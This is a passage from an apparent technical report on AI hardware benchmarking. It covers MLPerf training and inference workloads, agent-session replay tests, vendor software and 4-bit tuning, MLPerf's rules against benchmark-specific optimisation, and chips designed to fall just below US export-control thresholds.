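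The test also covers two newer techniques. Multi-head latent attention shrinks the KV cache by storing a compressed version of the keys and values. DeepSeek's load balancing adjusts the router directly when some experts receive too many tokens, whereas older methods added a penalty to the training loss.

The smaller addition, GPT-OSS 20B, has 21 billion weights, uses 3.6 billion per token, and trains on a single server with eight GPUs. Entrants start from random weights and train on part of C4, the web text that the Llama tests also use. According to MLCommons, the main obstacle in designing the test was random variation between runs. On the same hardware, one run might need 170,000 samples to reach the target and another 250,000.

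The task force measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, and reduced it from about 15 per cent to under 5. It found that the test had been shuffling its validation data before each check, which made a sparse model's error fluctuate. The task force therefore fixed the 1,024 samples used. It also prescribed how to set the random starting weights and raised a constant in the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, from the 10⁻⁸ common in modern models to 10⁻⁵.

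Each entrant has to run the test ten times. If the runs vary by 5 per cent, their mean varies by about 1.6 per cent, and two equally fast systems will differ by more than 4.4 per cent only one time in twenty. With 15 per cent variation, that gap would have been 13 per cent, too wide to separate many competing chips. Reducing the variation requires a recipe that departs slightly from normal practice, though none of these changes should much affect the speed of a training step.

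Entrants in June also used several recipes for training in 4-bit formats. MLCommons argues that the quality target exposes any harm from these recipes. As with GPT-3, though, the measured part of training may be too short for the harm to appear. The GPT-OSS 20B test took about 6.5 hours on the systems used to set the target.

The new workloads appear to have replaced RetinaNet, for object detection, and the graph network R-GAT. Both are in NVIDIA's table of workloads for November 2025, but neither is in its table for June 2026, where the only remaining image workload is the generator Flux.1.

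### Retrieval and reinforcement learning

The September inference round drew a record 30 organisations, according to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Its main addition is a test of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from a collection of documents. One model turns the question into a list of numbers, a search program finds passages with similar numbers, another model ranks those passages, and a language model writes the answer. The test times this whole process, whereas the suite's other tests each time a single model.

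That is closer to what many companies run, but the result reflects the accelerator's speed less closely. If the accelerator accounts for 70 per cent of the time and the search for the rest, a chip twice as fast finishes the job only 1.54 times as fast. MLPerf's founders avoided most reinforcement-learning tasks in 2018 for a similar reason.

By November 2026 reinforcement learning was too important to leave out. The new test in Training v6.1 uses Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), as Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Training v6.1*, reports. In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward r, for instance 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training procedure then computes an advantage for each answer:

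advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two answers out of eight pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer gets −0.58. The procedure adjusts the weights to make the words in the passing answers more likely and those in the failing answers less likely, and then the model tries new problems.

Each cycle therefore includes decode, which generates the answers, and ordinary training on those answers. Google ran the test on 640 of its Ironwood TPUs. Code generation and training ran at the same time, so the training chips spent less than 3 per cent of the run waiting. In 18 minutes, the system reached 0.765 accuracy on coding problems, above the target of 0.69.

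A workload of this kind raises a problem for any scheme that adds up ratings. Take the roofline figures for the H20, 1.19 on memory-bound work and 0.15 on compute-bound work, and assume that an H100 cluster would spend 70 per cent of its time writing answers and 30 per cent learning. Used alone, the H20 rates

1 / (0.7/1.19 + 0.3/0.15) = 0.39

so 100 H100s and 100 H20s add up to 139 H100-equivalents. But an operator who owns both would use the H20s only to write answers. There they do the work of 119 H100s, and the H100s do all of the learning and the rest of the writing. The mixed cluster then performs like 219 H100s, over half as many again as the sum of the ratings. Network delays and idle time would reduce the gain in practice. The rating of a chip on this workload nevertheless depends on which other chips its owner has, and a test of uniform systems cannot show that.

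### Why agents broke fixed-length tests

Inference tests for language models have mostly sent separate requests of fixed or similar length, commonly with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX* that this measures current work inaccurately. They place the shift to agents in November 2025 and say that agents now dominate production traffic. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the chip industry and was launching a rival test, so the claim needs independent confirmation. They do cite OpenAI figures showing that business spending on agents passed spending on ChatGPT in April 2026.

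An agent's context grows with every step, since each request to the model repeats the instructions and all earlier replies and tool results. NVIDIA (2026) plots this growth for 230 recorded sessions in MLPerf's agent test. The median context is about 30,000 tokens at the first response and about 200,000 at the 300th, though relatively few sessions run that long.

Almost all of that text is repeated from earlier requests. If a session grew evenly between those two lengths, its 300 requests would contain 34.5 million tokens of context, but only 200,000 distinct ones. A server that keeps the KV cache between steps processes each of those tokens once, while one that discards it reprocesses the whole context at every step, over 170 times as many tokens in total. A test made of independent requests doesn't measure the benefit of keeping the cache, so it gives far too much weight to prefill and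 peak throughput.

Storage replaces prefill as the bottleneck. Llama-3-70B's cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, so a single user's 200,000-token session needs 66 GB, most of an H100's memory. Newer models compress the cache, but a server still has to hold hundreds of sessions. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* describes how the operator must therefore send each request to the chip that already holds its history, and move caches to ordinary memory or disks when the accelerator is full. Agents may also start several short-lived helpers at once, each with its own cache, so demand for memory comes in bursts.

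When a session pauses while a tool runs, its cache still takes up accelerator memory. The operator can leave the cache there and serve fewer users, or move it to the host computer and fetch it back later. A typical link between an H100 and its host carries about 64 GB per second, so fetching the 66 GB would take about a second. Moving the cache is worthwhile if the tool runs for a minute but pointless if it runs for half a second. A fixed-length test has no such pauses, so it does not measure this tradeoff.

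### Replaying recorded work

Testers record an agent's session and replay it on each system, because a live agent may take a different route to the answer each time, which would give one chip more work than another. The system under test receives the recorded requests in order, with their accumulated context and with pauses where the tools ran, and it must do all the computation needed to generate the replies. The context therefore grows the same way on every system, and each system has the same opportunities to reuse its cache.

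If a chip runs the model in a low-precision format and the model makes more mistakes, a live agent would need extra steps to recover. Replay doesn't measure this extra work because the recording has a fixed number of steps. All three main agent tests add accuracy checks to guard against this.

| | AA-AgentPerf | AgentX 1.0 | MLPerf Endpoints v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | June 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
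| Data | Agents fixing problems in public code repositories | Coding sessions by SemiAnalysis staff | Coding sessions and business workflows |
| Access to data | Private, with a sample for tuning | Public | Not stated |
| Context (tokens) | 5,000 to 131,000, average 27,000 | Up to 1 million | Median rises from 30,000 to 200,000 |
| Models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, with GPT-OSS 120B to follow | Several | Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
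| Main result | Agents served per megawatt at a set speed | Performance at different numbers of users | Throughput and speed per user at each load tested |

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains how the company, which tests AI models and services, measures how many simulated agents a system can serve. It sets three levels of service for DeepSeek V4 Pro, based on what commercial providers offer. At the slowest level, three-quarters of requests must run at 20 tokens per second or more, and 95 per cent must receive their first token within 10 seconds. The fastest level requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within 3 seconds. The program doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the maximum.

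The sessions have up to 200 steps and involve more than 12 programming languages. They come from agents assigned repository problems, not from customers. The pauses are also artificial. NVIDIA says the test draws them from a distribution with a median of one second. The power measurement counts only the accelerators and excludes processors, network and cooling, which makes systems that need a lot of this other equipment look more efficient than they are.

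AgentX began with 393 sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for real work. The replay keeps the original timing. The sessions reflect only one company's habits and one tool. SemiAnalysis replaced the text to protect confidential material but kept the pattern of repeated blocks, so cache reuse should be realistic. Speculative decoding and expert routing may not be, because both depend on the content of the text.

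Because AgentX is published, anyone can check it easily, but vendors can also see exactly what to tune for. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its data private to discourage such tuning, so outsiders have to trust its description of the data.

The three tests differ most in context length. The median MLPerf session starts with more tokens than the average AA-AgentPerf request, and AgentX goes up to a million tokens. Artificial Analysis plans to extend its sessions to a million tokens too. These differences matter because a chip with little memory may perform respectably at 27,000 tokens and badly at 500,000. Deciding which test is most representative would require traffic records from a broad set of providers, which nobody has published.

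### Endpoints and measured operating points

MLPerf's older inference tests run the load generator and the model on the same system as one program. Endpoints separates them, so the test program sends requests over a network to any service and needs only its address. MLCommons wants this to cover commercial cloud services as well as machines that the entrant owns. Readers can use a cloud service's result to rate a chip only if the operator discloses which chips answered the requests and how many.

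AMD, Google, Intel, KRAI and NVIDIA supplied results for a demonstration version, v0.5, using models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Coder 480B. MLCommons then planned to accept entries at any time from the second quarter of 2026, instead of on two fixed dates a year, and to keep peer review and audits. A vendor can start with a few measurements and add more as its software improves. But entries in the same list may be many months apart, so a difference between two chips may be partly due to newer software.

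Endpoints also gives up the single score. An entrant runs the test with different numbers of simultaneous requests, and each run is an operating point with its own total throughput and its own speed per user. More requests normally raise the first and lower the second. A buyer who needs at least x tokens per second for each user reads off the best run that achieved it:

throughput at x = the highest throughput among runs with a speed per user of at least x

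This produces a stepped graph. MLCommons rejected smooth curves because a system can run out of memory or become very slow between two measured points, so a curve through them would show speeds that nobody achieved.

However, the staircase can exaggerate differences. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) uses a version 1.0 comparison on Kimi K3 to claim that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips achieve a more than tenfold gain per watt over the GB300. The required speed is 50 tokens per second per user. The GB300's best qualifying run handled 48 simultaneous requests at 56.2 tokens per second per user and produced 2,210 tokens per second in total. Suppose its next run had produced 4,000 tokens per second in total, but only 48 per user. The staircase would ignore that run. A straight line between the two runs would give a total of about 3,560 tokens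 per second at the required speed, which would reduce the claimed gain from 11 times to 7 times.

Nvidia's own tests give very different ratings for the new chip, even in the same autumn:

| Workload | Vera Rubin rating (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Training v6.1, per GPU | up to 2 |
| Inference v6.1, apparently DeepSeek-R1 | 1.95 |
| Endpoints v1.0, Kimi K3, per kilowatt | 11 |
| Endpoints v1.0, Kimi K3, per accelerator | 28 |

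The second figure comes from HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), and the last two follow from the throughput, power and chip counts that Koparkar gives. The Vera Rubin results on Kimi K3 were provisional, pending MLCommons review. The Vera Rubin runs also had longer waits for the first token, with 10 per cent of requests taking more than 4.7 seconds, against 2.3 seconds on the GB300.

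A required speed can turn a modest difference between chips into a large difference in their ratings. At 50 tokens per second, each decode step can take at most 20 milliseconds. If an older chip needs 18 milliseconds to fetch the weights and another 0.05 for each user's cache, it has 2 milliseconds left for the caches and can serve 40 users. A chip twice as fast at everything needs 9 milliseconds and 0.025, so it has 11 milliseconds left and can serve 440 users, which gives it a rating of 11 relative to the older chip. If the required speed were 20 tokens per second, the two chips would serve 640 and 1,640 users, and the faster one would rate 2.6.

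The rating depends heavily on how close the required speed is to the older chip's limit. This probably explains part of another Nvidia claim, that the GB300 serves up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at the fastest level of AA-AgentPerf. That claim also calls for caution because Nvidia's engineers configured the GB300, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and warns that it may have more room to improve. A vendor allowed to choose the operating point can raise or lower the rating within wide limits without breaking any rule. Publishing the whole set of points helps protect buyers, but anyone who needs one number per chip still has to fix the speed in advance.

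### From a model's release to its first result

The tables below show the number of calendar months from a model's public release to its first MLPerf results. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, so for that model the count starts from the paper that described it.

| Inference workload | Model released | First results | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | September 2023 | 27 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | March 2024 | 8 |
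| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | March 2024 | 8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | August 2024 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | April 2025 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | September 2025 | 14 |
| Wan 2.2 | July 2025 | April 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL | September 2025 | April 2026 | 7 |

| Training workload | Model released | First results | Months |
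|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | May 2020 | June 2023 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | November 2022 | November 2023 | 12 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | July 2023 | June 2024 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | June 2025 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | November 2025 | 16 |
| Flux.1 | August 2024 | November 2025 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | June 2026 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | August 2025 | June 2026 | 10 |
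| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | November 2026 | 9 |

After the first language models, the delay for inference settled at seven to nine months, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which replaced another small model and did not need to be new. The delay for training is longer, with a median of 12 months. MLPerf's timetable accounts for less than half of that, since its rules require the training group to freeze a model only about five and a half months before publication. The rest is time spent choosing the model and making its runs repeatable.

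There are signs that benchmarks are adopting new models sooner. Digital Matters lists Qwen3.6-27B among the models in the September inference round. The Qwen3.6 series followed Qwen3.5, so the model was at most seven months old. Rolling submissions in Endpoints should also help, because they remove the wait for the next six-monthly round, which averages three months for a model that is ready at a random time. Adding a model still requires recording sessions and setting accuracy targets.

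Benchmarks can take longer to cover a kind of work than to cover a particular model. DeepSeek-V3 became a benchmark 18 months after its release, but sparse models as a class had gone about two years without a pretraining test. The delay was shorter for agents. If Quilici and colleagues are right about November 2025, Artificial Analysis had an agent test after seven months, and MLPerf had one for small machines within ten months and one for data centres within a year.

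A workload also keeps ageing after it enters the suite. Entrants still ran Llama 2 70B in the September 2026 inference round, when the model was over three years old, and in November the training suite still included a test of fine-tuning it. In June, 512 GB300 GPUs finished that fine-tuning test in 24 seconds, and 64 finished the recommendation test DLRM-DCNv2 in 40 seconds. In 2020, runs of about that length led Google's Jeff Dean to ask for bigger benchmarks.

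## How vendors tune software and chips to what is measured

When a workload stays in MLPerf for several rounds, vendors' engineers have that long to speed it up. Their work may help every customer, only customers with similar jobs, or nobody outside the test. Chip designers also tune their products to US export limits, in that case to keep the measured number down.

### Telling real gains from test gains

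A general gain speeds up most AI work on a chip, as faster matrix multiplication code would in a library that most programs call. A narrow gain speeds up only work that resembles the benchmark, such as when code is written for the layer sizes of one model. A test-only gain disappears outside the test, as would happen if a system stored the answers to the benchmark's questions.

A tester can't tell from the score alone whether a speed-up is general or limited to the benchmark. The tester has to measure it on work the vendor did not expect, as Glaeser did with his near-copies of SPEC's eqntott. For a language model, that means running the old and new software on the benchmark, then on the same model with fresh prompts of similar length, and then on a different model that no benchmark suite includes.

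| Gain | Same model, fresh prompts | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| General | Remains | Mostly remains |
| Narrow | Remains | Mostly disappears |
| Test-only | Disappears | Disappears |

Software updates usually mix general and narrow gains, so the useful measure is how much of the speed-up carries over to another model. A small carry-over can be misleading, because even a general improvement adds little to a model that engineers have already tuned well. A narrow gain distorts a rating only to the extent that customers run workloads it doesn't speed up.

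### Software gains on the same chips

The GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs, has MLPerf inference results from September 2025 and April 2026. Nvidia compares the two sets per GPU.

| Test | September 2025, tokens/s per GPU | April 2026, tokens/s per GPU | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
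| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

The server scenario's delay limits reduced DeepSeek-R1 throughput by half in September but by only 18 per cent in April. The 2.77-fold gain is therefore the product of a 1.68-fold gain also seen in the offline test and a 1.65-fold gain from meeting the limits more efficiently. This split is approximate because the figures come from several entries.

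NVIDIA credits two changes for the server and offline gains. One was using fewer, faster kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip. Normally one kernel writes its result to memory and the next reads it back. Engineers can fuse the two into a single kernel that keeps the result on the chip, which avoids the memory traffic and the delay of starting a second kernel.

The other change balanced attention work more evenly across GPUs. In this arrangement, each GPU computes attention for its own share of the requests, then exchanges tokens with the others for the expert layers. A GPU with a long new prompt finishes its attention late, and the others wait for it. Spreading prompts more evenly shortens the wait. This probably helped the server scenario most, because prompts arrive there at random times.

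The Decoder attributes the 2.7-fold gain partly to other techniques, which NVIDIA lists only for the new interactive scenario:

- Disaggregated serving puts prefill and decode on separate GPUs, so that a new prompt does not interrupt answers in progress.
- Wide expert parallelism spreads the experts over more GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts per layer, so each of 8 GPUs would hold 32 of them, but each of 64 GPUs would hold only 4 and could fetch them in an eighth of the time.
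- Multi-token prediction is DeepSeek's form of speculative decoding.

NVIDIA's attribution is more plausible, at least for multi-token prediction, because MLPerf allowed speculative decoding on DeepSeek-R1 only in the interactive scenario. NVIDIA also lists KV-aware routing for that scenario, which estimates how much computation a request would need on each available GPU before choosing where to send it.

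Several facts suggest that customers also benefited from much of the gain. Nebius, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia hardware, produced the 2.77-fold result, and the serving software is open source. Outside MLPerf, engineers more than doubled the H20's output on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through software, so gains of this size do not depend on a benchmark. But Llama 3.1 405B gained much less over the same months. It is a dense model and had been in the suite for one round longer, so it may have had less room to improve. It is also an MLPerf workload, so it is a poor guide to performance on workloads that nobody tuned for. A better test would run the September and April software on a large model outside the suite, but nobody appears to have published one.

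### A rating fixed at launch

A chip's rating changes whenever software improves faster on that chip than on the reference chip, or the other way round:

rating now = rating at launch × (software gain on the chip / software gain on the reference chip)

In September 2025, a GB300 GPU ran the DeepSeek-R1 server test 5.2 times as fast as an H200. With the April software, it ran 14.5 times as fast as the H200 had in September. If better software had also made the H200 1.5 times as fast by then, the GB300's April advantage would be 9.7 times, still nearly twice September's 5.2. All of these ratios are uncertain because NVIDIA's H200 figure was unverified.

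The error usually lowers a new chip's rating, because engineers have had years to tune code for an older reference chip such as the H100, while code for the new chip is immature. The rating will therefore tend to rise after launch. NVIDIA (2026) compared its new Vera Rubin chips with what it called a highly optimised GB300 baseline in the November training round, and found them 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU. By the day the official results appeared, NVIDIA had rerun three of the seven tests with newer software and reported shorter times, which MLCommons had not verified.

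Training gains also differ between vendors. According to Schilling, entries in Training v6.1 improved by about 20 per cent on unchanged AMD hardware and by 20 to 85 per cent on unchanged Nvidia hardware. Two systems that started with equal performance could therefore have ended up as much as 54 per cent apart (1.85/1.2).

A chip's launch rating might be too high for a customer with an unusual model. Vendors know the benchmark models months before the deadline and can prepare code for them, while this customer may wait much longer for good software. The launch rating then describes only the workloads with the best-prepared software. The same rating would be too low for a customer running DeepSeek-R1 a year later.

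### Four-bit arithmetic

Shorter number formats offer a larger and more lasting gain than most code changes because they speed up both arithmetic and memory traffic, but they reduce precision.

A 4-bit number has 16 possible codes, which Nvidia's NVFP4 format assigns to 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the corresponding negative values. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale, and the chip multiplies each number by it. If the largest weight in a block is 0.12, the scale is about 0.02, so that 6 stands for 0.12. A weight of 0.052 is then 2.6 on this scale and rounds to 3, which stands for 0.06, an error of 15 per cent. Errors of that size are common, but they partly cancel when the chip adds up thousands of products. Including the shared scale, NVFP4 needs 4.5 bits per number. MXFP4, an industry standard, needs 4.25 bits because it shares each scale among 32 numbers, but it fits the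 numbers less closely, partly because its scales must be powers of two.

MLPerf limits the loss of accuracy by setting minimum requirements, such as the 99 per cent rule for DeepSeek-R1. Entrants get no credit for exceeding the minimum, so they have a strong incentive to choose the fastest number format that passes. Customers who can accept the same small loss get the full speedup, but those who need the reference accuracy may get none of it.

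The accuracy rule has a large effect on ratings because it determines which number formats pass. On compute-bound work in 16-bit numbers, the B200 rates 2.28 relative to the H100. The rating hardly changes if both use 8-bit numbers, because both chips double their speed. In 4-bit numbers the B200 doubles its speed again, to about 9,000 teraFLOP/s, but the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic and stays at its 8-bit speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s, so the B200's rating rises to 4.5.

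The difference is smaller for memory-bound work, because an H100 can also reduce its memory traffic by storing weights in 4 bits and expanding them just before the arithmetic. A comparison that uses 4-bit weights only on the newer chip would exaggerate that chip's advantage in decode.

In November 2025, NVIDIA became the first to use a four-bit format, NVFP4, in MLPerf's training suite. Low precision is harder to use in training than in inference because errors in one step affect all later ones. NVIDIA recovered some accuracy with "healing", which switches part of a run to higher precision. Its entries ran the last few iterations in an 8-bit format. In June 2026, AMD used MXFP4, also a four-bit format, for both of its language-model entries, after using an 8-bit format in its previous submission.

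Healing improves the model just before MLPerf measures its quality. A developer could use the same method at the end of a full training run, so the gain is not limited to the test, though the timing may look suspicious. The doubt about short test runs remains, as it did with GPT-3.

MLCommons has begun to make these choices easier to see. Its *CORRECTION* (2026), the amended announcement of the June training results, has a graphic headed "Lowest Numerical Precision". The announcement describes the variety of 4-bit recipes but sets out no rule that entrants must disclose theirs. Knowing the lowest precision helps a reader avoid comparing an 8-bit run with a 4-bit one, but two runs with the same label may still differ a good deal in how much of the run, and which layers, used that precision.

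Pavan Yalamanchili, who co-chairs the training group, said in the same announcement that some of the 4-bit implementations are more flexible than others. If so, part of the gain is limited to certain models, and a buyer whose model is outside the suite would have to test the recipe on that model.

### Choosing which tests to enter

A vendor can also improve its published record by leaving out weak results, since MLPerf lets entrants skip workloads. The Decoder reports that only Nvidia entered all the new models and scenarios in the April 2026 inference round. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-VL and entered the video model Wan 2.2 in the open division. Intel concentrated on workstation GPUs. Google submitted no results for its Ironwood TPUs, and Cerebras, which specialises in inference chips, did not take part.

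AMD's tests did allow some direct comparisons. The Decoder gives AMD's figures for its MI355X against two Nvidia chips, in systems with eight GPUs.

| Test | MI355X speed (B200 = 1) | MI355X speed (B300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, offline | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 70B, server | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, offline | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 1.15 | 0.82 |

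From this table, the MI355X looks roughly equal to the B200 and somewhat slower than the B300, which may be right for these two models. But the table has no comparison for DeepSeek-R1, the suite's largest mixture-of-experts model, which depends heavily on the links between chips. Nvidia was the only vendor with DeepSeek-R1 results when the test first appeared, and in April it was the only one to enter the interactive scenario. Even a workload that represents real use very well can't be used to compare vendors if only one of them runs it.

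NVIDIA's full set of Vera Rubin results gives an idea of how much selection can matter:

| Training v6.1 test | Vera Rubin speed per GPU (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA | 1.5 |
| Flux.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, reinforcement learning | 1.4 |
| DLRMv4, recommendation | 1.4 |

The geometric mean of the gains is 1.56. A vendor that had entered only DeepSeek-V3 would have shown a gain of 2, 28 per cent higher. NVIDIA entered all seven tests, but its headline figure is "up to 2x", so a reader who stops there also overestimates the overall gain.

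A chip with a missing result may be slow, or it might do well with better software. Tuning a large model for MLPerf takes skilled engineers several months, and a smaller company may have none to spare. In either case, the missing results would probably have been worse than the published ones, so an average of the published results tends to overstate the chip's performance. Counting missing results as zero would be just as wrong, since the chip can presumably run the model at some speed.

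The training suite has the same problem. Nvidia was the only company to enter every test in June and again in November, when 80 per cent of closed-division entries ran on its hardware. Google describes Ironwood results in pretraining and reinforcement learning, but its other entries in that round used Nvidia GPUs. Schilling found only one test in the round that allowed a clean three-way comparison.

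### MLPerf's rules against tuning

The rules against tuning date from the start of the inference suite. MLPerf (2019), a draft written before the first round, states that a system "should not detect and behave differently for benchmarks". It also forbids encoding any information about the test data in the software, and is accompanied by lists of permitted and forbidden techniques.

| Permitted | Forbidden |
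|---|---|
| Rearranging data in memory | Storing questions or answers |
| Fusing operations | Merging identical requests |
| Choosing a different number format for each operation | Removing nonzero weights |
| Changing batch size while running | Changing weights during the timed run |
| Skipping calculations that do not affect the result | Predicting busy and quiet periods from the load generator's code |

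One rule on quantization requires the description of the method to be far smaller than the weights it produces. Otherwise, an entrant could hide a complete set of retrained weights in the description.

The rules mostly forbid gains that appear only in the test, but some small ones are legal. ResNet-50 can return both its best guess and a probability for every class of image. The benchmark uses only the guess, so the 2019 draft rules let entrants skip computing the probabilities. A customer who needs them would have to do that extra computation. The draft also says that an entrant whose system's delays vary could run a test many times and submit the best result. It calls this "very naughty" but includes no check against it.

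Speculative decoding needed stricter rules because its speed depends on how easily the drafting component can guess the text. *Introducing SPEED-Bench* (2026) makes the same point and criticises existing tests for relying on unrepresentative data. The questions in the DeepSeek-R1 test come from public datasets, so an entrant could have trained the drafting component on them. With three drafted tokens, a component whose guesses are right 80 per cent of the time produces 2.95 tokens per pass, while one that has memorised the answers produces 4. Customers would not see this gain of up to 36 per cent. The ban on retraining the component prevents this, and MLCommons also forbids storing its weights in a shorter number format or manipulating its acceptance rate in any other way.

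GPT-OSS 120B created another opening because its speed and accuracy runs use different data. An entrant could run the easy summaries in a fast, inaccurate configuration and switch to a careful one for the hard questions. MLCommons added two checks:

- TEST07 sends the graduate-level science questions to the system while it runs in the speed configuration, and checks the answers.
- TEST09 checks that the summaries in the speed run are on average within 10 per cent of the reference length.

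TEST07 uses only the science dataset, one of the three accuracy datasets, because running all three would take too much computing time. A configuration that damaged accuracy in mathematics or programming but not in science would therefore pass. TEST09 leaves little room to gain speed by lengthening answers. An answer that is 10 per cent longer spreads the prefill over more tokens, which would raise tokens per second by about 5 per cent on an H20 and 1 per cent on an H100, according to the roofline estimate for this test.

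Under *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022), the auditor compares the machine's parts and software versions with those the entrant reported, and reruns any tests the auditor chooses. MLPerf treats a difference of more than 2 per cent from the submitted result as material. To detect stored answers, the auditor can ask the entrant to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer. A system that runs the model will then give bad answers at about the same speed, so answers that stay good show that the system is not running it.

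The guidelines also address software that works well on only one model. The entrant must make a reasonable effort to explain how it would optimise another model, or the same one with different dimensions. It may do this by running BERT with a different vocabulary size, a near-copy of the kind Glaeser used, or by pointing to its own developer blog posts if the auditor finds them sufficient. Blog posts are much weaker evidence, and allowing them leaves it largely to the auditor to judge whether a gain is too narrow.

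There appears to be no public finding that a vendor deliberately broke MLPerf's anti-tuning rules, and no known equivalent of SPEC's notice about Intel's compiler. The review process corrected about 40 problems in the first inference round, but Reddi and colleagues described errors, not deception. The lack of public findings is weak evidence that vendors comply, because MLPerf keeps its rulings confidential and deletes a round's private files after the next round appears. The committee may also waive problems that change performance by less than 2 per cent in total, provided the entrant fixes them next time. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether serious violations are rare or the committee settles them in private.

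### Chips designed to an export limit

US export controls have produced the clearest cases of hardware fitted to a measurement. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 GB/s in total.

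BIS later named the speed measure Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the chip's ordinary peak throughput. BIS uses the number format that gives the highest result and excludes gains from sparsity. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The 8-bit calculation, 1,979 × 8, gives almost the same figure.

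The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s, so it just met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic performance but slowed its links to 400 GB/s. The H800 did the same for the H100, whose links carry 900 GB/s. The slower links didn't affect work on a single chip and mattered most in large training runs. Even there, software could recover much of the lost performance. DeepSeek trained V3, later an MLPerf workload, on 2,048 H800s.

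In October 2023 BIS removed the condition on links, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. Without this limit, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones that fell below the TPP threshold.

| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
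|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Within weeks there were reports of three new Nvidia chips for China. Each fits below the thresholds in a different way.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Threshold it stays just below |
|---|---|---|---|
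| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20's density is low because it has far less arithmetic throughput than an H100 on a die of the same size, about 814 square millimetres. Its TPP is 0.15 times that of an H100. When two chips use the same number formats, the ratio of their TPPs is their relative rating on compute-bound work. But the 2023 thresholds did not include memory bandwidth and no longer included link speed. Nvidia gave the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100 and restored the 900 GB/s links, so the H20 can beat an H100 at decode.

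Short number formats also affect TPP differently from MLPerf results. TPP is speed multiplied by the format's length in bits, so doubling the speed by halving the length leaves it unchanged. The B200 has a TPP of 36,000 in either 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, 2.3 times that of the H100, although it is about 4.5 times as fast as the H100 where 4-bit numbers are accurate enough. A designer can still raise TPP by speeding up one format more than the others. NVIDIA lists Blackwell Ultra at 15 petaFLOP/s in the 4-bit format NVFP4. If that figure excludes sparsity, the chip's TPP is 60,000.

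The US government first restricted memory bandwidth by letter. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Under a general rule issued in January 2026, BIS would consider licences for China case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for chips of this class.

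This criterion decides how BIS reviews an application. The definition of a controlled chip still uses TPP and performance density. The H200 (TPP of about 15,800, memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s) and AMD's MI325X (about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s) qualify for the more lenient review. The B200 exceeds both limits.

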